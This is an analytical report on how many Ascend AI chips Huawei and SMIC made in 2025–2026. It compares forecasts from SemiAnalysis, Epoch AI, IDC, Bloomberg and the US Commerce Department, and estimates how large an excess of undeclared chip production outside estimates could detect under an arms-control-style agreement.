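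Huawei calls the memory HBM. According to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), its name is HiBL 1.0, and Huawei has not explained where or how it is made. If SemiAnalysis's forecast was about right, CXMT's HBM lines could not have supplied it. At 128 GB each, 750,000 950PRs contain 96 million GB of memory, three times as much as 2 million stacks of 16 GB.

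The 950PR's slower memory is a drawback, but Huawei designed the chip for reading a user's prompt, when memory speed matters less because a language model does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches. Huawei intends the 950DT for writing the answer, which requires the model to fetch the same data repeatedly. Customers evidently accepted the 950PR's slower memory. Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that most of Huawei's orders for the year were for that chip.

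SemiAnalysis's forecast of domestic HBM was therefore close to Epoch AI's later one, but a poor guide to the number of chips. The 950PR accounts for about 60% of the difference between 250,000 chips and 1.5 million, and foreign memory accounts for most of the rest. A memory limit applies to a particular design, and a company short of one component has a strong reason to change the design. Inspectors who monitored only HBM would have missed half the units in Epoch AI's model.

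If memory didn't limit production of the 950PR, SMIC's chip output may well have. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* predicts that 750,000 units will fall short of demand, so Huawei would presumably make more if it could. At the defect density estimated earlier for N+2, the dies for 750,000 units would take only about 2,900 wafers per month, a small part of any published estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity. SMIC could still be the limit if yields on N+3 are much lower than that defect density implies, or if few of its lines can run N+3. Packaging could also be the bottleneck.

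SemiAnalysis's forecasts for logic dies deserve similar caution. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were unlimited and Ascend took up to 20,000 of SMIC's wafers per month. Even with no packaging losses, that would require 10 million working dies (two per chip) from 240,000 wafers, or about 42 per wafer. At 80 gross dies per wafer, the yield would have to be 52%, well above the 20–40% that seemed reasonable for 2025.

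### Packaging losses

Zafar estimates in *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* that Huawei had enough dies for a million 910Cs but, at CSIS's packaging yield of 75%, could expect only about 750,000 finished chips. A failed package can waste two working logic dies and eight stacks of memory, so packaging losses do more harm when memory is scarce.

A package with more parts has more chances to fail. If attaching each of the 910C's ten dies and memory stacks were an independent step, a 75% yield would mean that each step succeeded 97.2% of the time. At that rate, the yield would be 87% for the 910B, which has five parts, and 84% for the 950DT, which has six. Epoch AI's use of an 80% yield for both the 910B and the 910C is therefore a simplification, but a fairly harmless one, because moving from 75% to 80% changes the number of finished chips by only 7%, far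 less than the uncertainty about smuggled memory.

A shortage of packaging capacity could also limit output. Epoch AI assumes that HBM is the tighter constraint through 2028 and notes that its figures for chips using domestic memory would be upper bounds if packaging or logic ran short first.

### From wafer to finished module

JPMorgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to make. 3DTested divides this into about six months for the wafer and two for packaging and module assembly. Tom's Hardware compares the eight months with about three at TSMC, but 3DTested's account suggests that the TSMC figure covers only the wafer. It is probably fairer to compare six months for a wafer at SMIC with three at TSMC. Multi-patterning adds steps, which would explain some of the difference.

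With an eight-month delay, the chips that Huawei finishes in 2026 come from wafers that SMIC started between May 2025 and April 2026. Suppose SMIC's advanced capacity rose steadily from 20,000 to 45,000 wafers per month during 2025, then to 60,000 during 2026, as SemiAnalysis's figures might suggest. Average capacity would be 52,500 wafers per month for calendar year 2026, but about 40,000 for May 2025 to April 2026. An analyst who ignored the delay would overestimate 2026 output by 30%.

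The delay also affects how to interpret the *Financial Times* report that the 950PR entered mass production in March 2026. If SMIC started the first wafers then, the first modules would have been ready in November, and Huawei could not have shipped close to 750,000 in 2026. If finished chips were coming off the line in March, SMIC must have started their wafers by about July 2025. The second reading fits better with the forecast in the trade publication *Capacity* of broader deliveries in the second half of 2026. It would mean that SMIC was making AI dies on N+3 about five months before TechInsights identified the process in a phone.

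Analysts also differ in when they count a chip as produced. 3DTested notes that JPMorgan counts chips at the wafer stage in its unit estimates. The bank forecast that Cambricon could get 300,000 to 350,000 large chips from SMIC in 2026, but some of those might not reach customers as finished modules until 2027. Shipments in 2026 could therefore be lower than the forecast even if the forecast is right.

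### Revenue, prices and targets

Huawei's AI chips brought in $7.5 billion in 2025, according to the *Financial Times*, and the company expected about $12 billion in 2026 from orders it had already received. Dividing revenue by the average price gives another estimate of units. The table applies card prices reported by Reuters in September 2026 to Epoch AI's model, using Reuters' exchange rate and counting each card as one unit.

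| Chip | Units in Epoch AI's model | Price at start of 2026 | Price in September 2026 | Revenue at start-of-year price | Revenue at September price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 60,000 yuan | over 80,000 yuan | $6.7 billion | $8.9 billion |
| 910C | 430,000 | 90,000 yuan | over 110,000 yuan | $5.8 billion | $7.0 billion |
| 950DT | 320,000 | not on sale | over 250,000 yuan | | $11.9 billion |

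The total at September prices is about $28 billion, more than twice Huawei's revenue forecast. At start-of-year prices, the 950PRs and 910Cs alone would bring in $12.5 billion. The forecast therefore fits sales of about 1.2 million chips, with no 950DTs, better than sales of 1.5 million. But the forecast dates from about April, before the price rises and before the 950DT was due to go on sale. Large customers may also pay less than the quoted prices, and Huawei may keep some chips for its own cloud business.

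The figures for 2025 are also hard to reconcile. If Huawei shipped 805,000 units, as Patel and colleagues forecast, the average price was about $9,300. But at 90,000 yuan each, the 653,000 910Cs in that forecast would alone have brought in $8.8 billion. Either Huawei charged less in 2025 than at the start of 2026, or it sold fewer chips than SemiAnalysis expected. Bloomberg's lower figure for the 910C somewhat supports the second explanation.

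Orders are a weaker guide than revenue, because customers can order chips that Huawei can't make. In *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, Peddie (2026) writes that Huawei admitted at its September conference that supply could not keep up with demand. A shortage can also inflate orders, because a customer that expects to receive half of what it orders may order twice as much as it needs.

Shipment targets are plans, and reports of them use different units. Bloomberg's sources said Huawei would raise its Ascend output to as many as 1.6 million dies in 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported a figure of 1.5 million units, which at two dies each would contain 3 million dies, nearly twice Bloomberg's figure. Huawei may have raised its plans in the meantime, perhaps because the 950PR no longer depended on scarce HBM.

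### China's total computing power

A broader check compares the chips China is thought to have with the work they do. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria, counts the supply. ChinaTalk is a newsletter on China and technology. Its median estimate is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million:

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
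| Foreign chips bought legally | about 460,000 |
| Smuggled foreign chips | 452,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely | 1,026,000 |

Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the figure in the third row, based on roughly 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. Zakaria took these counts from Epoch AI, so they are not an independent check on Epoch AI's estimates. Remote access is the largest and least certain item.

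In a companion article, ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino started from demand. Corvino estimated that China's chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and other services keep the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously. Chips in service are not always busy, so Corvino divided by 55% to get 431,000. Adding 128,000 for training gives a minimum of about 558,000. Corvino then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are active at a given moment:

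558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The two authors did not share their numbers until both had finished, yet their estimates were strikingly close. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* later described them as converging on roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million. But the demand-side estimate depends heavily on the 20% figure. Corvino considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible; 10% gives 5.6 million and 30% gives 1.9 million.

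The last step may also count idle time twice. The 558,000 already allows for chips that sit idle between requests and between training runs. If 20% is the share of chips computing at any moment, it should apply to the average number in use, which is the 237,000 plus about 34,000 for training. The total would then be about 1.4 million. If 20% is the share of chips installed in working clusters, the original calculation is correct, but it implies that four-fifths of China's chips are not in regular service, which is hard to believe when Huawei can't meet its orders.

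A reader's comment under Zakaria's article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). That is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if officials counted 16-bit arithmetic, or about 800,000 if they counted 8-bit. Zakaria's total, excluding remote access, is 1.8 million, so the 16-bit figure would support it fairly well.

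None of this narrows the estimate of Huawei's production much. Removing every Huawei chip from the supply-side count would lower it to 2.1 million H100-equivalents, and doubling their number would raise it to 3.5 million. Both totals lie within Corvino's range. The uncertainty about smuggled Nvidia chips is almost twice as large as Huawei's entire contribution to the count. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

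## Combining the evidence, and why published estimates differ

In June 2025 a US official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Most private estimates were near 800,000. Part of the gap exists because people were counting different things, but some of the disagreement is real. The close agreement among the higher estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks.

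### The estimates for 2025

The official, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler, put Huawei's "Ascend chip production capacity" for 2025 "at or below 200,000", according to Reuters' *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* (2025). A week earlier, TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China’s Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025) had relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000 910Bs and 910Cs that year. The most useful later figure is from the market-research firm IDC, which found that Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in China in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026).

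The table's last column converts each estimate to the number of logic dies in the chips. Where a source gives no product mix, the low end of the range assumes all the chips are 910Bs (one die each) and the high end assumes all are 910Cs (two each).

| Date | Source | Estimate | What it counts | Type of source | Logic dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Kessler, via Reuters | at or below 200,000 | Huawei's capacity to produce Ascend chips | Official assessment, no method given | 0.2–0.4 million |
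| June 2025 | *Wall Street Journal*, via TrendForce | over 800,000 | 910Bs and 910Cs to be delivered | Press report | 0.8–1.6 million |
| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Ascend units shipped, including 653,000 910Cs | Consultancy's data and model | 1.46 million |
| September 2025 | Bloomberg | about 300,000 | 910Cs only | Unnamed insiders | 0.6 million |
| September 2025 | Bloomberg | up to 1 million | Dies for all Ascend chips, including inventory | Unnamed insiders | up to 1.0 million |
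| December 2025 | People familiar with Huawei's plans, via McGuire | 300,000–400,000 | AI chips to be produced | Unnamed insiders | 0.3–0.8 million |
| December 2025 | McGuire | 400,000 and 800,000 | 910Cs produced, in a median and a high case | Think-tank scenarios | 0.8 and 1.6 million |
| April 2026 | IDC, via Khaleej Times | about 812,000 | AI chips shipped in China | Market research | 0.8–1.6 million |
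| 2026 | Epoch AI | 800,000 | Ascend units produced | Research group's estimate | 1.3–1.4 million |

Epoch AI's range comes from its count of 910,000 chips for late 2024 and 2025 together, assuming Huawei made the extra 110,000 in 2024.

Bloomberg's two figures suggest that much of the gap comes from differences in what is being counted. The 300,000 910Cs need 600,000 of the million dies. If the other 400,000 dies went into 910Bs, Huawei's total was 700,000 units, only 13% below SemiAnalysis's 805,000. Anyone who mistook the 300,000 for Huawei's whole output would have thought SemiAnalysis's estimate was more than two and a half times Bloomberg's. The two sources still disagree by a factor of 2.2 about 910Cs and nearly 1.5 about dies.

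At least one private source suggests a total well below 800,000. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.123 million high-end cloud AI accelerators in 2026, up 136%. That implies the whole industry shipped about 900,000 in 2025, compared with IDC's 1.65 million. If Huawei had half of the smaller total, it shipped about 450,000. DIGITIMES may define "high-end" more narrowly, which would explain at least some of the difference.

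### What the Commerce Department's figure could mean

TrendForce reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick estimated China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips, "such as those used in AI training or smartphones". That number can't be right if it includes smartphone chips, because China makes over 50 million of those a year, according to McGuire in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*.

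A slip of the tongue is unlikely to explain Lutnick's figure for China, because Kessler confirmed it as the government's assessment eight days after the Senate hearing on 4 June. Rev's transcript of the hearing, *Lutnick Testifies on Budget Request*, does suggest that Lutnick could have mixed up two numbers. When Senator Chris Coons asked how many AI chips the United States would make compared with China, Lutnick replied that the US was making 200,000 wafers, which could hold 16 million dies of the 910B's size. Moments later, he said "chips" about another American figure and corrected it to "wafers".

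Zafar describes that exchange in *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. Representative Bill Huizenga asked whether the 200,000 covered Huawei's advanced AI chips or all Chinese ones, and Kessler answered with the figure for Ascend capacity. Representative Ami Bera called it "a surprisingly small number". Kessler warned the committee not to take much comfort from it, because China was investing heavily.

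Analysts also disagreed about the Commerce figure of 200,000. Patel and colleagues called it "significantly off the mark" and argued that SMIC could soon make more than a million Ascend dies a year with less than 10% of its advanced wafers. Their argument is about early 2026, however, and counts dies rather than finished chips. McGuire told ChinaTalk that Bloomberg's report "validates" the Commerce figure because Bloomberg's number, 300,000, is close to it, but Bloomberg's number counts only 910Cs.

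The figure of 200,000 is very hard to defend as a count of all the AI chips Huawei shipped in 2025. It is a quarter of IDC's figure. Reuters put Huawei's AI chip revenue that year at $7.5 billion, which would come to $37,500 per chip, almost three times the price of a 910C at the start of 2026. According to CSIS, Huawei had more than 2 million dies from TSMC, which alone were enough for 750,000 910Cs at a packaging yield of 75%.

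The figure is much more plausible if Kessler meant only chips with SMIC's dies. Making 200,000 910Cs would take about 2,800 SMIC wafers per month, assuming CSIS's packaging yield and 16 working dies per wafer. If SemiAnalysis's totals for 2024 and 2025 are right, the remaining chips would have used about 2.1 million TSMC dies, within the range of stockpile estimates. On this reading, the Commerce Department and SemiAnalysis could both be correct about 2025.

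But Kessler didn't mention SMIC or TSMC, and projected that "most or all" of the chips would go to companies in China, which sounds like a forecast of total deliveries. This reading also conflicts with Patel and colleagues' forecast that SMIC's own dies would be enough for almost 1.5 million chips in 2025, more than seven times the Commerce figure. Unless that forecast already included TSMC's dies, the disagreement about SMIC is larger than the disagreement about Huawei.

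Another, simpler possibility is that the Commerce Department picked up a number Huawei had given customers. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had told customers earlier that year it was ready to sell them 200,000 910Cs by the end of December, with about 100,000 more reserved for its own cloud business and perhaps for state projects. Bloomberg gives no month, and this explanation works only if Huawei said it before Kessler testified in June. In that case, Kessler's figure would count only 910Cs for outside buyers, which fits his remark about deliveries.

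The public evidence doesn't show which reading is right. Kessler (2026) gave Congress no new figure for Huawei's output in *FY27 BIS Budget*. Until someone at the Commerce Department explains the 200,000 figure, it is safest to leave it out of any average of total estimates.

### The estimates for 2026

Forecasts for 2026 vary even more, because Huawei's product mix changed after some analysts had made theirs. RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported in March that Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 950PRs, a chip that analysts had hardly considered in earlier forecasts. The 950's dies are smaller than the 910C's, so the table gives the estimates in H100-equivalents instead of dies, using Epoch AI's values of about 0.5 for a 950 and 0.8 for a 910C.

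| Date | Source | Estimate | What it counts | Type of source | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 250,000–300,000 | 910Cs that Chinese-made HBM could support | Consultancy's model | 200,000–240,000 |
| September 2025 | Bloomberg | 600,000 | 910Cs to be made | Unnamed insiders | 480,000 |
| September 2025 | Bloomberg | up to 1.6 million | Dies across two types of chip | Unnamed insiders | about 530,000 |
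| December 2025 | McGuire | 1 million and 2 million | AI chips produced, half 910Cs and half 950s | Think-tank scenarios | 650,000 and 1.3 million |
| March 2026 | RTHK | about 750,000 | 950PRs to be shipped | Two unnamed insiders | 375,000 |
| 2026 | *Wall Street Journal*, via Epoch AI | 1.5 million | Ascend units to be shipped | Press report | Mix not given |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 1.5 million | Ascend units produced | Research group's model | 880,000 |
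| Undated | DIGITIMES | over half of 2.123 million | High-end accelerators shipped | Market-research forecast | at least 530,000 |

Bloomberg's 1.6 million dies were for a planned 700,000 units. Its sources expected 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 units of a new chip with four. The 700,000 total is less than half of what the *Wall Street Journal* and Epoch AI later reported, but adding the 750,000 950PRs gives 1.45 million, almost exactly their total. Huawei may have added the 950PR to the plan that Bloomberg described, although Epoch AI expects fewer 910Cs than Bloomberg's sources did.

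### A combined calculation

Published totals rarely come with error bars, so the calculation below shows how uncertainty in the inputs affects the total. It estimates how many 910Cs SMIC's dies could supply in a year if memory were unlimited. The input ranges are illustrative and reflect one reading of the evidence on wafers, yield and packaging. Each should have a 90% chance of containing the true value.

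Because the inputs multiply, what matters for each is the ratio of the top of its range to the bottom. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the squares of the logarithms add up:

**ln(total ratio) = √[(ln 2.86)² + (ln 2.00)² + (ln 1.21)²] ≈ 1.27**

The total ratio is then e^1.27, or about 3.6. Each input's share of the variance is its squared logarithm divided by the sum of the three squared logarithms.

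| Input | Illustrative 90% range | Top ÷ bottom | Share of variance | Total ratio if this input were known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend wafers per month | 7,000–20,000 | 2.86 | 68% | 2.1 |
| Yield | 20–40% | 2.00 | 30% | 2.9 |
| Packaging yield | 70–85% | 1.21 | 2% | 3.5 |

With 80 gross dies per wafer, the central estimate is about 1.2 million 910Cs a year, and the 90% range is 660,000 to 2.3 million. Measuring packaging yield perfectly would hardly narrow that range. An exact wafer count would narrow it most, but the top would still be twice the bottom.

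Multiplying all the low values together, and then all the high ones, gives a range of 470,000 to 3.3 million, a ratio of 6.9. That range is too wide if the errors are independent, because it assumes they are all in the same direction. But they may not be fully independent. Patel and colleagues write that SMIC gives Ascend few wafers partly because large dies yield poorly and phone chips make better business sense, so an analyst who overestimates yield may also overestimate how many wafers Ascend gets. A correlation of 0.5 between these two errors raises the total ratio from 3.6 to 4.6.

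The wafer range is a bigger problem. The low end of the result, 660,000 910Cs, would contain 1.3 million SMIC dies. The total estimates for 2025 imply that all of Huawei's finished chips contained roughly 1.0 to 1.5 million dies, counting those made by TSMC. Either SMIC stored a great many dies that year, or it started far fewer than 7,000 Ascend wafers per month.

The die balance in an earlier section allowed for as few as 1,600 wafers per month. Using that as the bottom of the range instead of 7,000 raises the total ratio to about 14, with wafers accounting for 92% of the variance. The range becomes 160,000 to 2.2 million 910Cs, wide enough to include the Commerce Department's figure. Without knowing how many Ascend dies came from TSMC, one therefore can't estimate SMIC's share to within a factor of ten.

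In the ChinaTalk interview, McGuire tried two sets of assumptions that show how quickly estimates diverge when several uncertain factors are multiplied together. The first set had a 30% yield, 75% packaging yield and 50% allocation, and the second had 10%, 50% and 25%. The second set gives one-ninth as many chips from the same wafers.

For finished chips, shipments and revenue are better evidence than this calculation, since they don't depend on who made the dies. Huawei's $7.5 billion in revenue equals sales of about 560,000 910Cs at the price from the start of 2026, or more chips if Huawei charged less or sold many 910Bs. This estimate and IDC's count suggest a range of 500,000 to 900,000 units for 2025, with the upper half more likely.

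### Estimates that share their sources

SemiAnalysis, Epoch AI and IDC all put Huawei's 2025 total between 800,000 and 812,000. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be, because Epoch AI's model starts from SemiAnalysis's count of 13 million memory stacks and also uses SemiAnalysis's figures for Chinese memory wafers. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's computing power, in turn, took its Huawei numbers from Epoch AI.

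Khaleej Times doesn't explain how IDC counted, so it's unclear whether IDC's estimate is independent. IDC's figure is within 1% of SemiAnalysis's. Two independent estimates with typical errors of 20% would come that close only about one time in 40. Both may be very accurate, or the match may be luck, but they could also share a source. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported a plan for more than 800,000 chips months before either of them published, and analysts who know such a number may adjust their assumptions until their own estimates are close to it.

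The value of agreeing estimates falls quickly when their errors are correlated. If *n* estimates are equally reliable and each pair has a correlation of ρ, together they are worth

effective number of independent estimates = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Four estimates with a correlation of 0.8 provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent estimates. That correlation is a guess, but treating them as four separate confirmations of 800,000 almost certainly overstates the evidence.

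The 2026 estimates have the same weakness. Half of Epoch AI's total comes from a plan for 750,000 950PRs, which RTHK attributes to two insiders. If they were wrong, or if Huawei changed its plan, Epoch AI's estimate and every article that quotes it would be wrong too.

Bloomberg's September 2025 report spread in a similar way. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence, the company's research arm, used what they called an "unconfirmed report" from their own newsroom. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* repeated the figures correctly and credited Bloomberg. In *invezz news on Huawei*, a post on the SemiWiki forum, DanX shared another site's rewrite of the story and remarked that it was "quite close to other reports and industry rumors". The rewrite's figures match Bloomberg's, so the similarity is unsurprising. Banks also circulate numbers, as with the yield estimates discussed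 earlier, where a broker's forecast closely resembled a newspaper's ratio.

### Errors in the retelling

The forum post also shows how easily dies can be confused with finished chips. Its summary gives Huawei's 2026 target as "1.6 million Ascend AI chips", although its text correctly says dies. Bloomberg's sources described 700,000 units, so a reader who took the summary to mean finished chips would overestimate the plan by a factor of 2.3.

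McGuire's article contains a more important error, noted earlier. It credits SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 200,000–300,000 finished chips for 2025, but SemiAnalysis had estimated 805,000.

The misattribution affected how McGuire presented the evidence. McGuire calls 800,000 chips a "very aggressive" assumption and "double the highest public estimates", but SemiAnalysis had published a slightly higher figure three months earlier, and the *Wall Street Journal* had reported a similar one before that. With the correct attribution, McGuire's high case would have been close to the leading private estimate, and the median case about half of it. The article's main conclusion still holds because, by its estimate, even 800,000 chips would give Huawei only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power.

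Estimates sometimes change when others repeat them. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that Huawei could not make a million Ascend chips in 2025 without foreign memory, but SemiAnalysis had said this about 2026. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that Huawei would be able to make "just 200,000" chips, while Kessler had said "at or below" that number. TrendForce's summary of CSIS's estimate that SMIC produced 20,000 7 nm wafers per month gave the figure as production *capacity*.

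Original sources can also contain mistakes. SemiAnalysis writes that 20,000 wafers per month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies per month. At 80 dies per wafer, that many wafers would yield only 1.6 million dies even if every die worked, so the text presumably means per year. If so, a reader who copied the sentence would overstate output by a factor of twelve. Checking a figure against the number of dies that fit on a wafer takes a minute and catches mistakes that comparing several news articles would miss.

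### What the sources stand to gain

Nearly everyone who publishes an estimate has a reason to prefer a high or a low one. Kessler gave the Commerce figure while defending a request for $303 million for BIS, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). A low number suggests that export controls work, but an official seeking more enforcement money could also use a high number to argue that the controls need strengthening. Kessler's warning that China was catching up supported that argument. A year later, Kessler asked Congress to raise the enforcement budget alone from $122 million to $301 million.

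Chip sellers have the opposite interest. McGuire argued in the ChinaTalk interview that US policy had come to allow sales to China only of chips slightly better than the best Chinese ones. This gives American companies a reason to exaggerate the quality and quantity of Huawei's chips. McGuire worked on China policy in the US government and wants to keep the controls, so a low estimate of Huawei's output helps McGuire's case. Using 800,000 as a high case was a good response to this problem, because the conclusion then doesn't depend on the low estimate being right.

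SemiAnalysis sells research and benefits when its findings are striking and exclusive. It also concludes that memory limits Huawei, which supports its advice to tighten controls on memory. Yet its estimate for 2025 was four times the Commerce Department's. Kessler, McGuire and SemiAnalysis all favour export controls, so their policy views can't explain why their numbers differ so much.

Huawei wants customers to believe that it can deliver. *Глава Huawei* (ServerNews, 2 October 2026) reported a claim by Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. Huawei admitted that figures for Nvidia's market share were hard to collect. IDC's data for 2025 show Nvidia well ahead, with 2.2 million cards to Huawei's 812,000. The claim could still be true for 2026, because Nvidia's sales in China may have collapsed, but it would then reveal little about how many chips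 Huawei made. Peddie reported that Huawei said at its September conference that supply can't keep up with demand. That statement is more credible because it tells customers that they may have to wait, though it might also encourage them to order early.

A source's motive for publishing a number is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't make the number false. The number's weight as evidence depends on how much more likely the source would be to publish it if it were true than if it were false. If Huawei would boast of strong sales 90% of the time when they were strong and 60% of the time when they were weak, the boast should raise the odds of strong sales by half, which makes it weak but useful evidence.

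### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody outside Huawei knows the true number, so these forecasts can only be compared with a later estimate. SemiAnalysis's forecast was 1% below IDC's estimate of 812,000 for 2025. The bank Mizuho's forecast of just over 700,000 was about 14% below IDC's estimate, and McGuire's median case was half of it. Kessler's ceiling, if it was meant as a total, was a quarter of it. Bloomberg's 300,000 can't be compared with IDC's estimate, because the published IDC data don't separate 910Cs from other chips.

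Some of these forecasts were also easier because they were made later in the year. SemiAnalysis published in September, with two-thirds of the year over, and McGuire in December. The *Wall Street Journal* published in the first half of the year, so it arguably has the best record, although it was reporting Huawei's plan rather than making an independent forecast.

In June 2025, TrendForce forecast that Chinese chipmakers would supply 40% of China's AI server market that year and imported chips about 42%. IDC's figures are 41% for Chinese companies and 59% for Nvidia and AMD together. TrendForce's forecast was accurate for the domestic share but much too low for imports, perhaps because the two firms define the market differently.

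SemiAnalysis's forecast that output would fall in 2026 without smuggling looks much less accurate than its forecast for 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is still about 1.27 million chips after excluding every chip that depends on smuggled memory. Huawei's expected 2026 revenue was at least 60% higher than in 2025, which would mean about 1.3 million chips if the average price stayed the same. The year is not over, and both comparisons rely on plans or models, but a fall in output now seems very unlikely.

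SemiAnalysis also changed its mind about who made Huawei's dies. Although it came closest on Huawei's total for 2025, it had badly overestimated SMIC's share of the work a year earlier. In autumn 2024, it wrote that Huawei had obtained thousands of wafers from TSMC, a relatively low volume compared with SMIC's production of the 910B, and it believed that SMIC had already run tens of thousands of wafers. A year later, it put the number of TSMC dies at more than 2.9 million, which would take at least 36,000 wafers, and wrote that SMIC had struggled to get production going.

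## How much undeclared production the estimates could reveal

If SMIC signed an agreement limiting AI chips, it would have to declare how many it made each year. Inspectors could compare that number with an outside estimate and raise an alarm if the estimate were far enough above it. With estimates as uncertain as today's, SMIC could make twice as many chips as it declared and go undetected almost half the time.

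### Turning an estimate into an alarm

The test can raise a false alarm if the foundry has told the truth but the estimate is too high, or miss a violation if the foundry has cheated but the estimate is too low to show it. Raising the alarm level makes false alarms rarer but missed violations more common, so the smallest detectable excess depends on how many of each the inspectors will accept.

The errors are easiest to measure in natural logarithms, which treat an estimate of twice the true output and an estimate of half of it as equally wrong. Let σ be the standard deviation of the error on that scale. If the errors follow a bell curve, 90% of them lie within 1.645σ of zero, so the 3.6-fold range calculated earlier implies

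**σ = ln 3.6 ÷ (2 × 1.645) ≈ 0.39**

Suppose inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm each year. The alarm should then sound only when the estimate exceeds the declared output by a factor of e^(1.645σ), or about 1.9. A foundry that really made 1.9 times its declared output would set it off only half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, true output has to be higher by another 0.842σ:

**smallest detectable output = declared output × e^((1.645 + 0.842) × σ) ≈ 2.6 × declared output**

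If declared output were 1.5 million units, Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei in 2026, and SMIC made all of them, true output would have to reach 3.9 million units before the excess could be detected. The smallest detectable excess is therefore 2.4 million units. At Epoch AI's ratio of 880,000 H100-equivalents to 1.5 million units, those undeclared chips would have the computing power of 1.4 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's entire 2026 output to equal 23 million H100s.

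The next table shows how the smallest detectable excess changes with the error rates that inspectors accept, again for 1.5 million declared units.

| False alarms | Violations caught | Undeclared units at the current error | Undeclared units at half the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 3.6 million | 1.3 million |
| 5% | 95% | 3.9 million | 1.3 million |
| 5% | 80% | 2.4 million | 930,000 |
| 20% | 80% | 1.4 million | 580,000 |

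Smaller violations would rarely be detected. With the estimates' current error and a 5% false-alarm rate, a foundry that made 20% more than it declared would trigger an alarm 12% of the time, and one that made 50% more would trigger it 28% of the time.

An alarm would also be weak proof of cheating. If inspectors initially put the chance of a 2.6-fold violation at 10%, an alarm would raise it to 64%. That would justify demanding an inspection, but probably not sanctions.

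The calculation assumes that the estimates are right on average. If they were 50% too high, inspectors would wrongly flag an honest foundry 28% of the time. If they were a third too low, a foundry would have to make 3.9 times its declared output before inspectors had an 80% chance of detecting the excess.

The 3.6-fold range may also be too wide for a single year, because part of it reflects growth. Its lowest wafer input matches Morgan Stanley's figure for 2025, as relayed by Zafar, and its highest is the most that Patel and colleagues assume for Ascend in their baseline scenario for 2026. But the range is 14-fold when it allows for doubt about whether SMIC or TSMC made the dies, and true output would then have to exceed seven times the declared amount for the estimates to reveal undeclared production.

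### Why repeating the estimate helps so little

Halving the error would reduce the smallest detectable output from 2.6 to 1.6 times the declared amount. A foundry declaring 1.5 million units could then hide about 930,000 more, or 540,000 H100-equivalents, before inspectors had an 80% chance of catching it.

Averaging published estimates doesn't remove an error that they all share. If four estimates were independent, averaging them would halve the error. At the correlation of 0.8 assumed earlier, averaging four lowers the smallest detectable output only from 2.6 to 2.4 times the declared amount, and averaging a hundred would hardly lower it further.

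Waiting several years has the same weakness, because analysts who misjudge the yield in one year will probably misjudge it in the next. A foundry that hid 300,000 units a year, 20% of its declared output, would have hidden 1.5 million after five years. If each year's errors were independent, the chance of at least one alarm over those years would be 47%, but an honest foundry would also have a 23% chance of setting one off. If the errors were the same every year, the chance of an alarm for the cheating foundry would stay at 12% over the five years.

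Errors shared by both years cancel when inspectors compare one year with another. If the errors in consecutive years have a correlation of 0.8, inspectors would have an 80% chance of noticing a sudden rise in output to about 1.8 times what the declarations implied. This works only if the foundry's declaration for the earlier year was honest. A foundry that cheated from the start, or increased its hidden output gradually, would avoid detection by this comparison.

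Shipment and revenue figures for 2025 gave a range about as narrow as the one after halving the error, but they cover only chips that Huawei sold openly. A chip delivered secretly to a government data centre would appear in neither a market researcher's count nor a revenue forecast. Evidence about wafers, equipment and materials could still reveal it, but estimates from that evidence have a wider range.

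### The limits in proposed agreements

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying and enforcing international AI agreements. Four state numerical limits, some on the total arithmetic used to train a model and others on the speed of a group of connected chips.

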